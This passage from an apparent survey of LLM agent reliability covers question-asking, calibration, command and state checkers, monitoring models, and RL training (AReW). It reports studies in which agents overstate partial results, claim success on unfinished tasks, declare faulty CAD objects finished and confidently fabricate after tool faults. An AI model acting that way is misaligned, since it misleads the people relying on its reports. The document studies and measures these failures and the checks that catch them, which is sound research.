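The separate figures clearly beat both baselines, but the last row shows that F1 does little to penalize needless questions. The share of correct decisions about whether to ask is a better measure. With separate figures, it averaged 68% in ALFWorld and 49% in WebShop, where asking every time or never would score about 50%. The agents were therefore selective about asking in ALFWorld but not in WebShop.

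The split may not fully explain the gain. The baselines' prompts had one sentence telling the agent to ask if the goal was ambiguous, while the new prompt had a detailed scale, a warning to be meticulous and a fixed rule. A baseline with equally forceful instructions might also have asked more often.

Asking more did not lead to more completed tasks. On the ALFWorld version with vague requests, the agents completed 37% of tasks on average with separate figures and 41% with the simplest baseline. In WebShop, they completed about 10% with either. Across all five benchmarks, the average fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was vague and little on the action.

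The agents also remained overconfident in their actions. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across methods and benchmarks, so an agent that used its confidence estimates to decide whether to check would often skip checks it needed.

Even a confidence score that predicts failure well may contain little information about confidence. In standard ALFWorld, the geometric mean of GPT-5.1's stated confidences over a run predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. When Matsnev replaced each stated confidence with a random number, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs last longer, and the geometric mean of random numbers tends to be lower when there are more of them.

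### Checking a command before it runs

A checker can inspect a command before the harness executes it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested one on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking the syntax and whether the called program exists caught half of all errors without a false alarm. Every false alarm came from comparing the command's options with the tool's help text, which is often incomplete.

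The rarer errors are, the larger the share of blocked commands that are false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 commands are invalid, this program stops about 48 of them, along with 95 valid ones. Two thirds of the commands it blocks would have been fine, so an agent that gave up on blocked commands would make fewer errors but get less done. Althoubi reports the same trade-off for file edits. A method that skipped edits when their location was uncertain made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied fewer edits.

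Checking the commands alone would not have saved the files in the directory example. Both `mkdir archive` and `mv jan.txt archive` are valid, and whether the second does damage depends on whether a directory called `archive` exists. The harness would have to check for that directory before each move and block the move if it was missing.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested checks of this kind on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the booking tools will, without returning an error, make changes that the airline's policy forbids. The researchers added fixed rules that read the current state and block forbidden changes. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. A blocked change produces an explicit rejection, so the agent can try something else. The checks therefore helped the agent complete more tasks as well as preventing errors.

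### Reading the state after an action

Other checks read the state after the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a general form in which each type of action has its own read-only test. The test returns "true" if the action had its intended effect, "false" if it did not, and "unknown" if the state is inconclusive.

The third result, "unknown", matters because some systems take time to show a change. If the test returned "false" too early, the harness might repeat an action that had already worked, such as a payment. With "unknown", it can wait and read the state again. The test also has to cover the whole effect. If it checks only that `archive` exists, it will pass a run in which one of the three files is missing.

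*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 144 matched pairs of runs, one run in each pair with such checks and one without. It counted a final report as wrong if the agent claimed success when the task was not done, or reported failure or doubt when it was. Checking reduced wrong reports by 0.28 on a scale where 1 means an improvement in every pair (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). In 27 pairs where an action had only partly worked and the agent overstated the result, the improvement was 0.52 (0.26 to 0.78). Checking did not improve a GPT model's reports, because the model already reported cautiously without it.

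These figures measure whether the agent's report was correct. An agent that changes "all three files are in `archive`" to "one file is missing" has corrected a confident error, but it still has to act on what it found to complete the task.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that built three-dimensional objects in computer-aided design software. A *silent failure* was an object that the software could display and the agent declared finished, but that failed at least one test of whether it matched the request. Agents that worked in a single pass produced 22 silent failures in 156 attempts and had a success rate of 64.1%. Agents that used tools and had to verify the object before finishing produced five silent failures and had a success rate of 77.6%. A third version with a separate checker produced four silent failures.

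The reduction in silent failures appeared in each of the three repetitions, so one lucky set of runs does not explain it. But the single-pass agents also could not work on the object step by step, and that difference may account for some of the extra successes. Verification did not make stated confidence reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in only 54% of its 39 attempts with tools and verification, while its average confidence was 0.98.

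A second language model can do the checking where no fixed test exists. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced nine kinds of tool fault into 30 tasks that the agent could still complete another way. Depending on the setting, 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. Agents typically accepted the bad data when they first saw it. A monitoring model compared the agent's work with the tool outputs and sent the agent corrections to make. This reduced fabrication and increased correct recoveries.

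This kind of check takes more resources than a file listing. Its timing also matters, though perhaps only slightly. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) used models that read text and images to check agents using computers and websites. Checking every five steps gave slightly better results than checking only at the end.

### Seeing information and not using it

Telling an agent to check is less effective than having the harness do it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced tool faults in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms that coincided with a real fault. Prompting the agents to check after every call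 did not eliminate the difference in detection between the two kinds of fault.

Agents can also overlook correct information that would help them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the agent's working folder contained a file called `solution.sh`. The researchers counted how often the solution appeared in an agent's input and how often the agent then opened, ran or requested it:

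| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

According to the help text in AppWorld, one command returned the complete solution to the task. This text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, and the model called the command in 0.5% of runs.

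To test whether agents had a good reason to ignore such a file, such as distrusting it or considering it cheating, Engländer and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning of agents that saw a solution and left it alone. It found no case in which an agent said it suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. Most never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. Written reasoning may not include every reason for a choice, but the agents used the file when told to. When instructed to look for it and run it, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs.

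More reasoning made agents more likely to use a solution they had seen. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did so in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Agents were less likely to use the solution when they had a dedicated file editor as well as the command line, although they completed more tasks.

A general instruction to check results had little effect on success. A prompt that told the agent to compare every output with what it had expected, and to decide whether it needed another command to verify the result, raised success on the original Terminal-Bench from 41.4% to 42.9%. A well-timed reminder worked better. When the harness prompted the agent to reflect just after the solution first appeared, use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. However, the harness could time the reminder only because the researchers knew which observation mattered.

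### How training can discourage looking

Reinforcement learning might seem a natural way to teach an agent to seek evidence and use it, because agents that do so should succeed more often. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, show how it can fail when the only reward depends on the final outcome. Suppose an agent has to diagnose a patient by asking questions:

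1. The agent asks which medicines the patient takes, and the answer points to the right diagnosis.
2. The agent doesn't revise its belief and gives the wrong diagnosis.
3. Training makes everything in the failed attempt less likely, including the good question.
4. The agent asks fewer useful questions, so it gets less evidence from which to learn how to revise its beliefs.

They call this *information self-locking* because weakness in either skill holds back the other. To test the first half of the explanation, they kept the agent's questions the same but passed the answers to a better method of updating beliefs. Useful questions were then much more strongly linked to reward.

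They also replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown":

| Correct diagnoses | Real answers | Every answer "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.3% | 30.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 55.5% |

Training raised the agent's accuracy by about 20 percentage points when it received the patient's real answers and by 25 points when it received none. The agent had therefore mostly become better at diagnosing from the initial description. Removing the patient's answers reduced its accuracy by half as much as before training, and it was more likely to stick with its first judgement. Someone who looked only at its success rate could have concluded that it had learned to investigate.

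The proposed correction, *AReW*, marks individual steps as helpful or unhelpful. A question counts as helpful if it brings new information, and a change of belief does if it raises the agent's confidence in the true answer. Standard training gives each step an *advantage*, a number that determines how much more or less likely the step becomes. AReW adds λ/P to the advantage of each helpful step and subtracts λ/N from that of each unhelpful one, where P and N are the numbers of helpful and unhelpful steps in the attempt and λ sets the strength of the correction. With two helpful questions and three unhelpful ones, each helpful question gains λ/2 and each unhelpful one loses λ/3. The changes add up to zero, so they move credit between steps without changing the reward for the attempt.

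Zou and colleagues tested two versions of AReW on seven tasks with two small models. Performance improved noticeably in 27 of the 28 combinations. On a hard troubleshooting task, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate was 21.3% with ordinary training, 36.0% when AReW marked only the questions, and 42.3% when it also marked the changes of belief. On one task that involved working out a user's preferences, the corresponding rates were 18.3%, 32.0% and 80.3%.

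In theory, the marks help as long as they are right more often than wrong. Reversing half of them at random on the preference task should therefore have removed the benefit, but the agent still scored 30.3%. It also scored higher with 20% of the marks reversed (65.0%) than with 10% (40.0%). Results on this task thus vary considerably between training runs, and the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

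AReW also helped on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. With ordinary training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model increasingly had the simulated user carry out repairs and used its own tools less. The model trained with AReW kept using its tools, and its average reward after the same amount of training was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training.

Scoring an agent's beliefs during training requires the true answer. A developer can supply it for a diagnosis with a known result, or for `mkdir` in a test environment where the harness can inspect the disk. The published gains are in task reward, so they do not show whether the agents were less confident in the cases they still got wrong.
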